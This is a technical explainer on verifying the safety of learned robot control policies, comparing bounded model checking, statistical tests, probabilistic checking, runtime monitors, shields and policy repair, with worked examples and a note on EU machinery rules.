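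Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, use a neural network as the model of the robot. They estimate the model's error on data held back from training, since a network usually predicts its training data better than new data. The check then assumes that the error takes the most harmful value within its bounds at every moment. If the controller fails this check, the method calculates which starting states are still safe. The method assumes that the error bounds are wide enough, and Gupta and Hwang rely on existing techniques to estimate them.

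A stronger statistical argument counts whole runs instead of single steps. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the engineer's equations and add ranges for disturbances, sensor noise and errors in the starting state. Their program then finds small ranges with which the model can account for every recorded run. If it sets the sizes of d ranges from n runs, the model will cover a new run with an average probability of at least

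1 − d/(n + 1)

For a pendulum with five such ranges, 500 runs are enough for more than 99.9999% confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. The researchers also used recordings from a large KUKA industrial robot, cut into half-second pieces. With 200 pieces and seven ranges, the formula guarantees 97% coverage on average, and the model covered about 98% of the held-out pieces.

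The property being checked determines how closely the model must match a run to cover it. For a rule such as "never more than 2 from the line", each measured value only has to lie in the model's reachable set for that step. For a rule that compares different steps, the model must be able to produce the whole sequence in a single run. The pendulum models fitted to the step-by-step standard met it for 99% of new runs, but could not reproduce any of those runs as a whole.

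If a model covers 95% of runs and an exhaustive search finds no violation in it, the robot should be safe in at least 95% of runs. That is a much weaker guarantee than the word "proof" suggests. With five ranges, an average coverage of 99.9% would require 4,999 recorded runs.

The formula also requires the new runs to come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. When a robot learns new parameters, it moves differently, so runs recorded with the old parameters may not represent its new behavior. Recording runs with the new parameters would mean using them before they had passed the check. An engineer can record a wide variety of movements in advance, but the percentage then applies to that mixture of movements and not to the new policy.

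Repairs and wear cause a similar problem. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend widening the ranges by judgement and repeating the safety analysis at once when a brake has changed but has not yet been remeasured. This gives no statistical guarantee until someone has measured the changed system and refitted the ranges. A gate should therefore recheck the parameters already on the robot, as well as the next candidates, after a change of motor or floor. The brake study had only eight tests, which the researchers consider too few for a useful guarantee.

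Collecting runs from a detailed simulator is easier than collecting them from the robot. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and such a simulator for every state, including states not in the data. Because the simulator stands in for the robot, the bound does not cover an effect missing from both the model and the simulator, such as a reflective wall.

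### Noticing when the robot leaves its model

A monitor can compare a running robot with its model. Fulton and Platzer use ModelPlex, which derives the monitor from the verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. In their simplest example, a car either accelerates at a fixed rate A or coasts. If it starts at speed v and accelerates for time t, its new speed must be v + At and it must have moved vt + At²/2. Starting at 10 metres per second, with A = 2 metres per second squared and t = 0.1 seconds, the car should reach 10.2 metres per second and travel 1.01 metres. If the measurements fit neither accelerating nor coasting, the monitor reports that the model is wrong.

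Fulton and Platzer prove that the safety result holds for a learning system as long as the monitor finds no mismatch and the system takes only actions that the verified controller allows. After a mismatch, the proof no longer applies, and their algorithm lets the system try any action. One version rewards the system for returning to situations that the model describes. In preliminary experiments, this reward reduced the number of unsafe states, but it does not guarantee safety.

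A monitor that tolerates differences of up to 0.05 between the predicted and actual positions would give early warning for the cart with a gain of 0.9 and a motor that is 25% too strong. From an offset of 1, the model predicts 0.1 after one step, but the cart is at −0.125, so the monitor would raise the alarm at step 1, one second before the cart breaks its limit. From an offset of 0.2, the first difference is 0.045, which is within the tolerance, so the alarm would not come until step 4, when the swings have grown slightly.

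Real measurements never match a prediction exactly, so every monitor needs some tolerance, and the checked model has to include it. If the monitor accepts an error of 0.05 at each step, the bounded check must also allow a disturbance of 0.05 at each step. Otherwise the cart could reach states the proof doesn't cover without triggering an alarm. A larger tolerance gives fewer false alarms but makes more parameters fail the check.

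*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The system drops any candidate that an observation contradicts. A gate could do the same for the cart's motor, with candidate strengths of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. At first it would accept only gains up to 0.8, which are safe for all three. From an offset of 1, a gain of 0.8 should take the cart to 0.4, 0.2 or 0, depending on the strength. If the cart arrives at 0.2, only the nominal strength of 1 remains, and the gate can accept gains up to 1.

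While the cart sits on the line, its motion can't rule out any of the three candidates, because all of them predict that it will stay there. One version of the 2019 algorithm therefore favours actions that can rule candidates out. The guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is correct and stays correct. If the motor grew stronger after the gate had dropped the 1.25 candidate, the gate would accept gains that are no longer safe.

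Some assumptions are hard to test with a yes-or-no comparison. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that each assumption behind a proof currently holds, then combine the estimates according to how the proof uses the assumptions. If a proof needs both an accurate laser and a dry floor, with probabilities of 95% and 90%, the chance that both hold is 85.5% if they are independent and at least 85% even if they are not.

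An alarm helps only if the robot can still do something safe. An alarm after the first step would have been useless to the cart that braked too late in front of a wall. An engineer who relies on a monitor therefore also has to check the emergency response from every state in which the alarm might sound, using a model that allows for the fault that triggered it.

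## What happens when the check fails?

After a failed check, the robot can keep its last accepted parameters while an engineer looks for the cause. This is easy to do, but the robot does not improve. To use what the robot has just learned, the engineer can train the policy further on the counterexample, change it directly or add a safe mode around it. All three take effort, so the engineer should first find out whether the fault is real.

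### A real fault or a false alarm?

The engineer runs the policy in a simulator from the counterexample's first state, with the same disturbances. If the simulated robot breaks the rule, the fault is real, at least in the model. If the run ends safely, the counterexample may come from an over-approximation.

For example, the line-following cart never exceeds its offset limit of 2 with a gain of 0.5. Suppose a checker stores one range for the present offset and another for the previous offset, but not how the two offsets are related. Both ranges start at −1 to 1. The range for the present offset grows to ±1.5 after one step, ±2 after two and ±2.75 after three, so the checker reports a possible violation at step 3. A replay from an offset of 1 gives offsets of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.25, all well within the limit.

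One safe replay does not prove that the alarm was false, because the range contains many other starts. The engineer can split the starting range at 0 and check each half. For starts from 0 to 1, the offset at step 3 lies between −1.5 and 1.25, and the bounds for the other half mirror these. Both halves pass at depth 3, so the alarm was false. Greater depths need more splits. Unlike narrowing the starting range, splitting keeps every start in the check, so it can't hide a real fault.

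Sometimes neither simulation nor verification shows whether a failed check reflects a real fault. Kresse and colleagues ran a car controller 1,000 times in simulation without a failure, but their verifier found a possible violation at step 3. They could not tell whether this was a rare fault or a false alarm. They changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of its state space, which took 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Because the change was so small, it hardly mattered whether the fault was real.

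### Training on the counterexample

If the fault is real, the engineer can add the counterexample to the training data and train again. Boetius and Leue (2024) list this among several ways to remove counterexamples from a learned model, along with training under explicit constraints and using specially designed networks.

A counterexample shows only one failing run, however. With a gain of 1.1, the cart fails from every start above about 0.864, but the solver may return only the run from 0.9. A neural network that learns to handle 0.9 may still fail from 0.95, and the new parameters need a full check after each round of training. Kresse and colleagues point out that repeated fine-tuning is not guaranteed to finish. When they trained cruise controllers for another 200,000 steps to make them safer, none became completely safe in simulation, and some lost much of their reward.

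Adding safety to the reward does not solve the problem either. In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) argue that learning with several objectives is not enough to make a robot's behaviour safe everywhere, and recommend automated repair.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) uses counterexamples to change what the network receives as input. It divides the robot's possible states into boxes and gives the network the edges of the current box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, so the checker needs to run the network only once per box. If a property fails, *Trainify* splits the boxes where it failed and continues training. In one task, where a car has to climb a hill, it splits a box covering positions from 0 to 0.2 into two at 0.1.

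Jin and colleagues do not test whether a counterexample is real, because a box does not identify the exact starting state that led to the failure. They split boxes after every counterexample, which can add unnecessary rounds of training and checking.

The tests covered six simulated control tasks, with 16 combinations of task, network and property. All 16 passed. For networks trained in the usual way, another tool, Verisig 2.0, proved the property in only eight combinations. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because Verisig did not support the property in six of the other eight. But simulations showed violations in three of those eight for the conventionally trained networks, and in none for the networks trained with boxes.

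### Changing the policy directly

An engineer can also correct the policy only where it goes wrong. The faulty action may come long before the violation, as with the cart that starts 70 centimetres from a wall and brakes one step too late. A repair has to make that cart brake at the first step, which would stop it 20 centimetres short of the wall.

Kresse and colleagues' method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and assign one action to each. When verification finds a possible violation, ReachECO tries other actions in the last cell before it. If none is safe, it goes back a step and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice at the next step, and so on. Two dangerous runs may pass through the same cell and need different actions there, so a solver looks for one set of actions that makes all the runs safe.

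The researchers repaired five cruise controllers this way and proved each one safe for all time. The repairs changed about 8% of the cells, whereas fine-tuning the same controllers until they passed changed 97%. To get the 8% figure, the researchers told the program in advance which states made a collision unavoidable. Without that information, the program changed about 13% of the cells and still succeeded.

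An ordinary neural network has no separate cells to edit, and changing one weight can affect the robot's actions in many situations. In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics*, Majd, Clark and colleagues change the weights by solving an optimisation problem with explicit safety constraints. They then verify that the new policy is locally safe.

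The method in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) repaired several unsafe policies but could not repair one for balancing a pendulum, which suggests that the method needs a reasonably good policy to start from.

### Reducing the probability of an accident

A yes/no check rejects a policy if even one unlucky sequence of random actions leads to an accident. A probabilistic check, like the one for the simulated air hockey arm, calculates how likely an accident is. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the probability F of failing within k steps from a state s by

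F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, k − 1)

Here P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. F is 1 in any failure state and 0 in any other state when no steps remain. Bounded model checking checks only whether F is above zero for some starting state, whereas a probabilistic check compares F with a limit.

If the probability is too high, a program can lower it by making dangerous moves less likely. Suppose a robot can move to a state with a 20% risk of an accident or to one with a 2% risk. Its risk is 11% if it chooses each half the time, but falls to 3.8% if it chooses the more dangerous state only 10% of the time. In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues (2015) repeat such changes and recalculate the risks until the risk from the starting state is within the limit. They prove that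 no change of this kind raises the risk from any state.

The repairs make dangerous moves rarer but never remove them, so a yes/no check that found an accident before a repair would find the same accident afterwards.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that has to cross a square grid with at most a 0.001 probability of entering a fatal state.

| Grid | Probability before repair | Probability after repair | Time spent on model checking |
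|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.8 s |
| 128 × 128 | 0.150 | 0.001 | 15 s |
| 256 × 256 | 0.130 | Below 0.001 | 129 s |
| 512 × 512 | 0.168 | 0.101 | Stopped after 45 minutes |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.104 | Stopped after 45 minutes |

The repairs themselves took a few thousandths of a second. On the 256 × 256 grid, the program spent 129 seconds recalculating the risks and 64 seconds choosing which states to repair. When it repaired 20 states between recalculations, it met the risk limit on the 512 × 512 grid in under three minutes. With 100 repairs between recalculations, it also finished on the largest grid, but the risk was still 0.036, or 36 times the limit.

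Even at the limit of 0.001 per trip, the chance of at least one fatal state in 1,000 trips is about 63%.

Related studies moved closer to practical use. *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement* (2013) reports effective repairs for iCub, a humanoid robot that learned in a simulator to reach for objects near obstacles. In their 2015 study of human-robot interaction, Pathak and colleagues considered a robot whose user can adjust its behaviour at home. These adjustments may make the robot unsafe again, so the check and any repair have to be repeatable after the robot leaves the factory.

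### Adding a braking mode

Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2019), in *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data*, trained a controller on recordings of people following other cars. The controller was a hybrid automaton in which each mode had a formula for setting the acceleration from the car's speed, its distance from the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. They translated it into a model for SpaceEx, a tool that over-approximates the set of states a system can reach. In the model, the car ahead could brake at any time, at up to 4 metres per second squared.

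The learned controller failed the check. The failure probably reflected a real flaw, because in a single-mode version the learned formula never commanded even half the available braking strength. The researchers explain that the training data contained no collisions or near-collisions, so the controller had no examples of emergency braking to learn from.

They then added a mode that brakes at full strength when the gap to the car ahead is too short, for example less than the distance the car covers in two seconds. With this mode, the controller passed in both highway and city traffic. A car that chose its acceleration at random also passed with this mode, so the proof depends on the braking rule, not the learned parameters. This is useful for a gate because further learning cannot invalidate the proof as long as the braking mode stays the same.

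The researchers also tried a rule based on braking distance. It passed too, but they advise against it because it keeps cars so far apart that it would cause traffic jams. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) raises another possible problem, frequent switching between the learned policy and the safe mode. The paper suggests repairing the learned policy as well as having a safety controller that can take over.

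### A repair tested on a prosthesis

In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) tested repaired policies on a robotic lower-leg prosthesis. The original policy learned from recordings of a healthy person walking and predicted the next 30 ankle angles. A second network predicted the resulting pressure on the heel. The researchers retrained the policy with a penalty for predicted pressures of 50 newtons per square centimetre or more, and increased the penalty until no sample in the training data broke the limit. In a separate repair, they limited how fast the ankle angle could change.

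In walking tests with one person, the heel pressure and the ankle's movement stayed within their limits. This hardware result is encouraging, but testing one person gives little evidence of how the policy would work for others. The repair also covers only the recorded samples, not every possible input. Majd and colleagues suggest using a reachability tool to check a wider range of inputs and adding any violations it finds to the training data.

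They also repaired a policy for a simulated wheeled robot in a hospital, using a network that predicted collisions instead of heel pressure. The repaired policy reached the destination on a larger share of trips, as the next table shows.

### How repair affects performance

A safer policy may perform the task better or worse than the original. The table compares policies with and without a repair, an added safe mode or, in the work of Jin and colleagues, training with boxes.

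| Study | Measure | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | Mean reward in cruise control | 2,434 | 3,861 |
| Majd and colleagues | Simulated hospital trips that reached their goal | 68.7% | 98.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | Error compared with human driving | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| Lin and colleagues | Jerk, or abruptness of acceleration | 0.004 | 0.037 |
| Jin and colleagues | Reward in the task with the largest loss | −26 | −29 |

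Safety and performance can improve together when the unsafe runs are also failures. A hospital robot that hits a wall, for example, does not reach its destination. The braking mode made the cruise controller's movements about ten times as abrupt, though still smoother than those of the human drivers, whose jerk was 0.057. Training with boxes earned more reward in four of Jin and colleagues' ten comparisons, less in two and the same in four.

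The loss was clearer for the prosthesis, where the repairs made the predicted ankle angles less accurate even on inputs for which the original policy had been safe. The error rose by 2% to 7% when the policy received pressure readings and by 30% when it did not. In the air hockey study, Pathak and colleagues also warn that repair can make a learned policy worse, though it did not have to in their experiments. Repaired parameters should therefore also have to pass a test of how well the robot does its job.

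### Training until the check passes

An exhaustive pass proves the same thing no matter how many attempts came before it. But if training uses the checker's results, it can favour parameters that are safe only within the limits of the check.

Suppose a program starts with a gain of 1.1 for the line-following cart and lowers it by 0.01 after each failure at depth 14. It rejects 1.1 and 1.09 and stops at 1.08. At that gain, the cart gets as far as 1.9999 from the line by step 14, so the gain correctly passes the check, but at step 17 the cart is 2.27 from the line. If the engineer had instead tried random gains until one passed, the chance of choosing a gain above 1 would have been only about 7%. The program chooses an unsafe gain because it stops at the first one that passes, which is right at the edge of what the check allows.

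Training can exploit a gap in the model in the same way. In Lin and colleagues' highway model, the car ahead never drives slower than 22 metres per second. If a car travelling at 33 metres per second came up behind a stationary one, a two-second rule would start full braking 66 metres away, but the car would need 136 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared. The model also leaves out delays, because SpaceEx can't keep track of a long history. If a program adjusted the rule until it passed this check, the check wouldn't favour a version that was safer with stationary cars or slow brakes.

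The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. Majd and colleagues repaired the hospital robot's policy using collision predictors of varying accuracy. The share of safe samples stayed above 94%, but when a predictor was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached its destination on fewer than 90% of trips. The policy had adapted to the predictor's mistakes, though its performance fell more than its safety.

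Jin and colleagues found some evidence in the other direction. When they added random noise to the states, policies trained with boxes lost reward more slowly than conventional ones, since a small error often leaves the state in the same box. But they used the same equations of motion for training and checking and did not test the policies on hardware, so their experiments could not show whether training had exploited an error in those equations. A direct test would take policies that had all passed the same check and compare, on a physical robot, those trained against the check with those that were not.

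One remedy is a second model that another engineer builds from separate measurements and keeps out of training. Suppose this model allows for a cart motor up to 25% stronger than expected, and the gain of 1.08 fails in it. If the program then lowers the gain until the cart passes in both models at depth 14, it stops at 0.86. With the strongest motor, that gain has the same effect as 1.075, so the swings still grow and the cart eventually exceeds its limit. Once the program has used the second model to choose the gain, that model no longer provides an independent check.

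It is better to treat a rejection by the second model as a sign that the first is missing something. The engineer can measure the motor, correct the first model and train again, then use a fresh model for the final check. For this cart, a proof covering all time and the full range of motor strengths would remove both gaps, but it would allow gains only up to 0.8. Without such a proof, the engineer can train to a stricter limit than the gate requires, so that training is less likely to stop just inside the gate's limit.

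## How does the check compare with statistical tests and run-time safeguards?

Bounded model checking has three main alternatives. A statistical test runs the policy many times in a simulator and counts the failures. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a failure is. A shield is a program that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the robot runs.

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | Work after each update |
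|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Equations for the closed loop, including the policy | No run of the model breaks the rule within k steps | A new search, which may not finish |
| Statistical test | A simulator and a way to draw random runs | With a stated confidence, at most a stated share of runs fail | Hundreds or thousands of simulated runs |
| Probabilistic model checking | Equations for the closed loop and the probability of each fault | An upper limit on the chance of failure within k steps | A new search |
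| Shield | A model of the robot and its surroundings, and reliable sensors during use | No violation in the model, whatever the policy chooses | None while the model stays the same |

### How many simulated runs are enough?

A statistical test, also called statistical model checking, draws starting states and disturbances at random and simulates a run from each. If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Suppose an engineer wants 99% confidence that p is at most 0.1%. Then a policy that fails more often than that must have at most a 1% chance of a clean record:

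0.999^n ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln(0.01)/ln(0.999) ≈ 4,602.9

The engineer therefore needs 4,603 runs without a failure. A limit ten times as strict, 0.01%, requires 46,050 such runs.

One failure does not necessarily rule out a policy. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula that also covers test records with failures. Under this formula, a policy with one failure in about 6,600 runs, or two in about 8,400, would meet the same 0.1% limit, provided the engineer fixed the number of runs in advance.

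The number of runs does not depend on the size of the network, so the test suits policies that no solver can handle. It also works if a supplier delivers the policy as a sealed program, the case GS and colleagues study. They count a run as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, because otherwise a policy could look safe by ending every run early.

A statistical test's result applies only to the mixture of runs that the engineer chose to draw from. Suppose that, with a certain gain, the line-following cart starts at an offset of 1 and reaches 2.001, just past the limit of 2. The cart then fails only if it starts more than 0.9995 from the line, which is 0.05% of the allowed starts. A test with 4,603 random starts would include none of these about 10% of the time, whereas a bounded model checker that finishes would always find one. The gain meets the test's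 standard because it fails in fewer than 0.1% of runs. But if the cart's charging station always leaves it exactly 1 from the line, the cart will exceed the limit on every run.

In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) applied a statistical test to 25 published policies for simulated walking robots, setting both the allowed failure rate and the allowed chance of a wrong pass to 1%. Only six policies passed. They also trained their own policies until these passed, and write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state. The test supports a weaker claim, because a policy that falls in just under 1% of runs would also meet the standard.

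### The cart-pole and quadrotor study

Curcio and colleagues also used this kind of test to decide which policies to try on hardware. They worked with a cart that balances a pole and with a quadrotor, each receiving 50 commands a second. For each robot, they first designed a simple linear controller and calculated a region of starting states from which that controller is provably safe, assuming that linear equations describe the robot.

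They then trained a neural network in simulation to work from the same region. If the statistical test found failures, they added those runs to the training set and trained again. When the network passed, they enlarged the region in one direction and repeated the process until the region could not grow in any direction. Both settings were again 1%. The guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, but the study does not give that number for the simulated runs.

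The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the provably safe region for the cart-pole and 224.04 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is much larger mainly because its state consists of 12 numbers, compared with four for the cart-pole. In both cases, the final region is on average about 57% wider in each direction. The guarantee for the provably safe region comes from a proof, while the guarantee for the final region is based on a sample.

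For comparison, the researchers trained four policies with SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One used plain SAC, and the other three used SAC with additions meant to make it safer. The table gives the share of simulated runs in which each policy broke a safety limit.

| Policy | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged region | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged region |
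|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the test, with or without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SAC | 13.66% | 20.20% | 8.58% | 18.69% |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.57% | 7.20% | 5.26% | 14.95% |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55% | 7.06% | 47.62% | 54.05% |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97% | 8.35% | 14.60% | 40.65% |

None of the four SAC policies passed, so the researchers did not run them on the robot. This was cautious, but it means the study cannot show whether rejected policies do worse than accepted ones on real hardware. The hardware trials compared the linear controller with two networks that had passed, one of them trained with random noise in its sensors and motors.

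Each run on the physical cart-pole lasted 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds, and the cart started 10, 20 or 28 centimetres from the target. The network trained with noise settled in 58 to 85 steps. The other network took 699 to 941 steps, and the linear controller took 953 or more. With a powerful fan blowing at the cart, the network trained with noise still settled within 86 steps.

All three controllers flew about equally well in the quadrotor manufacturer's detailed simulator. On the real drone, the network trained with noise followed the course most accurately, with and without the fan. The linear controller was slower and failed when the fan was on. It was the only one with a mathematical proof, but the proof assumed linear motion and no wind. Sampled runs in a realistic simulator can therefore be more useful than a proof about a crude model.

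Passing the statistical test was not sufficient either. Curcio and colleagues also tried networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the same test in the original, smaller region. The cart-pole network trained without noise could not keep the system stable, and neither quadrotor network completed the course in the manufacturer's simulator. They conclude that the size of the region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. This is plausible, but the later networks had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the difference.

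The method needs a lot of computing power. On up to 1,000 processor cores, training and testing took about two hours for the cart-pole and 14 to 32 hours for the quadrotor. The SAC policies took about four and ten hours on a single core.

### Repeated attempts

A learning robot produces new parameters again and again, and a statistical test can pass an unsafe candidate by luck. If each unsafe candidate has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent candidates passes is

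1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) calculates that the chance of at least one error exceeds one half after 14 updates when each is tested at 95% confidence, and after 139 at 99.5%. An exhaustive check does not accumulate error in this way.

This objection applies to the two studies that trained policies until they passed, because they repeated the test at the same 1% setting after every failure. If ten unsafe candidates each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that one of them passed would be nearly 10%.

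The remedy is to fix a total allowance for the robot's lifetime and give each test a share. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, start from a schedule that gives test number n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)). The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than 1. With a total allowance of 5% and a failure limit of 0.1%, the schedule has these consequences:

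| Test | Allowed chance of a wrong pass | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2nd | 0.83% | 4,786 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 9,032 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 16,804 |

The thousandth test needs less than five times as many runs as the first. That increase is manageable in a fast simulator but could be impractical on hardware, so Tangri and Calliess test each new policy using recordings of the old one. The new policy doesn't run until it passes. If the old policy turns left 20% of the time in some situation and the new one would do so 30% of the time, each recorded left turn in that situation counts 1.5 times. If the new policy fails, the same recordings can be used to test the next candidate.

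A poor simulator produces fewer good candidates but does not weaken this guarantee, because the recordings come from the robot's actual surroundings. In that respect the method is stronger than any check of a model. It was the best of the safe methods in three tasks, though all three used a second simulator in place of the real world. Its definition of safety is looser, because a policy passes if its average penalty for violations stays below a limit, so the robot may still collide occasionally. The guarantee also assumes that the robot's surroundings do not change.

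### Calculating the probability instead

Suppose a faulty motor has a 20% chance of carrying out each command twice, and a policy fails only if this happens seven times in a row. The chance of that is 1 in 78,125, but a bounded model checker would still reject the policy.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents MOSAIC, a program that calculates an upper limit on the probability of such failures. It divides the possible states into boxes and splits each box until the network chooses the same action everywhere inside a piece. It then calculates which boxes the robot could reach next, with and without the fault, and assumes the worst case wherever a box leaves the outcome uncertain. The resulting limit applies to every starting state in a box, whereas a statistical test gives only an average over starting states, which can hide a small group of very dangerous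 ones.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum and a cart-pole with the 20% motor fault, using networks with three layers of 64 units. Calculating seven steps took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart-pole. At 50 commands a second, seven steps last 0.14 seconds. A simulator can easily cover a thousand steps, so for most robots a statistical test is the more practical way to estimate the probability of failure.

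### How a shield works

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two shield designs. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield inspects the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

To build a shield, a program starts with a list of the unsafe states. It adds every state from which the surroundings could force the robot into a listed state, and repeats this until the list stops growing. The shield then permits only actions that keep the robot out of the listed states.

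The cart that rolls towards a wall at 20 centimetres per step shows the effect of the shield. Braking takes 5 centimetres per step off its speed, so it covers 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 50 centimetres before it stops. Rolling on for one more step uses another 20, so the cart may do that only if it is more than 70 centimetres from the wall. The learned braking distance was 69 centimetres, so the cart hit the wall when it started at 70. With the shield, it brakes at once from that start and stops 20 centimetres short of the wall. The shield does not have to intervene from the other 19 starts, so the cart avoids the wall from all 20, even with the parameter that the gate rejected.

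Computing the shield does not involve the policy, so the size of the network makes no difference and the shield needs no update when the parameters change. The shield also protects the robot during learning, when a check before use cannot help because the robot is still trying unchecked actions.

Like a gate, a shield depends on an accurate model. If the real brakes slow the cart by only 4 centimetres per step, the cart needs 60 centimetres to stop. The shield would let it roll from 71 centimetres from the wall to 51, and the cart would then hit the wall. A gate with the same model would accept a braking distance of 70 centimetres, and the cart would also crash. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep a robot out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera system recognises an obstacle.

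When no action is perfectly safe, a shield can allow actions that keep the chance of failure within a set number of steps at or below a limit. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a policy can still exceed this limit by taking repeated risks. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps and one action carries a 10% risk each time. The shield permits the action at every step because the robot could avoid further risk afterwards. A policy that takes the action all four times has a 34% chance of failure.

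### Shields that learn about the robot

A shield with cautious assumptions can make a robot very slow. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* offers a way to relax those assumptions during use. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that has to stop before a certain point. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and receives a command every second. If it accelerates once more, it covers 20.5 metres in that second and then has to brake from 21 metres per second. With a braking rate b, it needs

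20.5 + 21²/(2b) metres

If the engineer knows only that b is at least 0.5, the shield must forbid acceleration within 461.5 metres of the stopping point. Once measurements show that b is at least 0.9, the distance falls to 265.5 metres.

An expert uses a theorem prover beforehand to prove that the rule is safe for every value the limits may take. While the train runs, the program only has to update the limits. It estimates them from noisy measurements, so the overall guarantee is probabilistic.

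Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, do something similar for a safeguard that keeps a margin for errors in its model. Too small a margin is unsafe, and too large a one may leave the robot with no permitted action. Their robot starts with a large margin that is known to be safe and collects evidence for a smaller one. In one example, the robot multiplies its evidence score by 1.05 after each step where the smaller margin would have been enough, and by 0.55 after each step where it would not have been. The robot may switch to the smaller margin when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 increases in a row. They tested the method only in simulation.

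### Is a check before use still worth it?

A robot with a good shield may not seem to need a gate, because the shield already covers every action the policy could choose, and a gate that uses the same model would share its errors.

The first reason to check a policy even when a run-time shield is in place is performance. If the policy keeps choosing unsafe actions, the shield will intervene constantly, and the robot may keep stopping and starting without finishing its work. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) presents a safeguard whose guarantee holds whatever the learned policy does. The study still adds a statistical test before use to estimate how often the robot would carry out the policy's own choices and how well it would perform.

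Shields can also fail, for example because a sensor freezes or the program responds too late. If a policy chooses a dangerous action once in 1,000 hours and the shield misses one such action in 100, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours. A gate that makes dangerous choices ten times rarer also makes accidents ten times rarer. These estimates hold only if the shield's failures are independent of the policy's. If a frozen sensor causes the policy to choose a dangerous action and also prevents the shield from detecting it, the shield adds much less protection.

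The choice therefore depends mostly on whether the robot has a safe fallback action, such as stopping. A slow wheeled robot can stop almost anywhere, so its engineers should build the shield first and use a statistical test to estimate how often it intervenes. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight, and a walking robot may fall if it freezes in mid-step. The safety of the policy itself matters more for such robots, so a check before each update is worth doing if a solver can handle the network.

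Bounded model checking can also check the shield. The engineer lets the modelled policy choose any action at every step and has the solver search for a run that breaks the rule despite the shield. If it finds none, the result holds for any parameters the robot later learns, up to the chosen depth, so the engineer need not repeat the check after each round of learning. This is often a better use of the solver than checking a large network.

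### What the rules require

Hansato's guide for importers, *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), explains that the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period. Some notices still give 14 January, the date in the regulation before it was corrected.

The regulation has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended learning. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and learning must not change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. If a self-evolving machine learning system performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it.

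Checking parameters before the robot uses them suits these rules well, but the regulation does not prescribe bounded model checking or any other verification method. Manufacturers may also find it easier to leave safety to a fixed shield, so that the learning component performs no safety function.

The EU's AI Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has moved the deadlines for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

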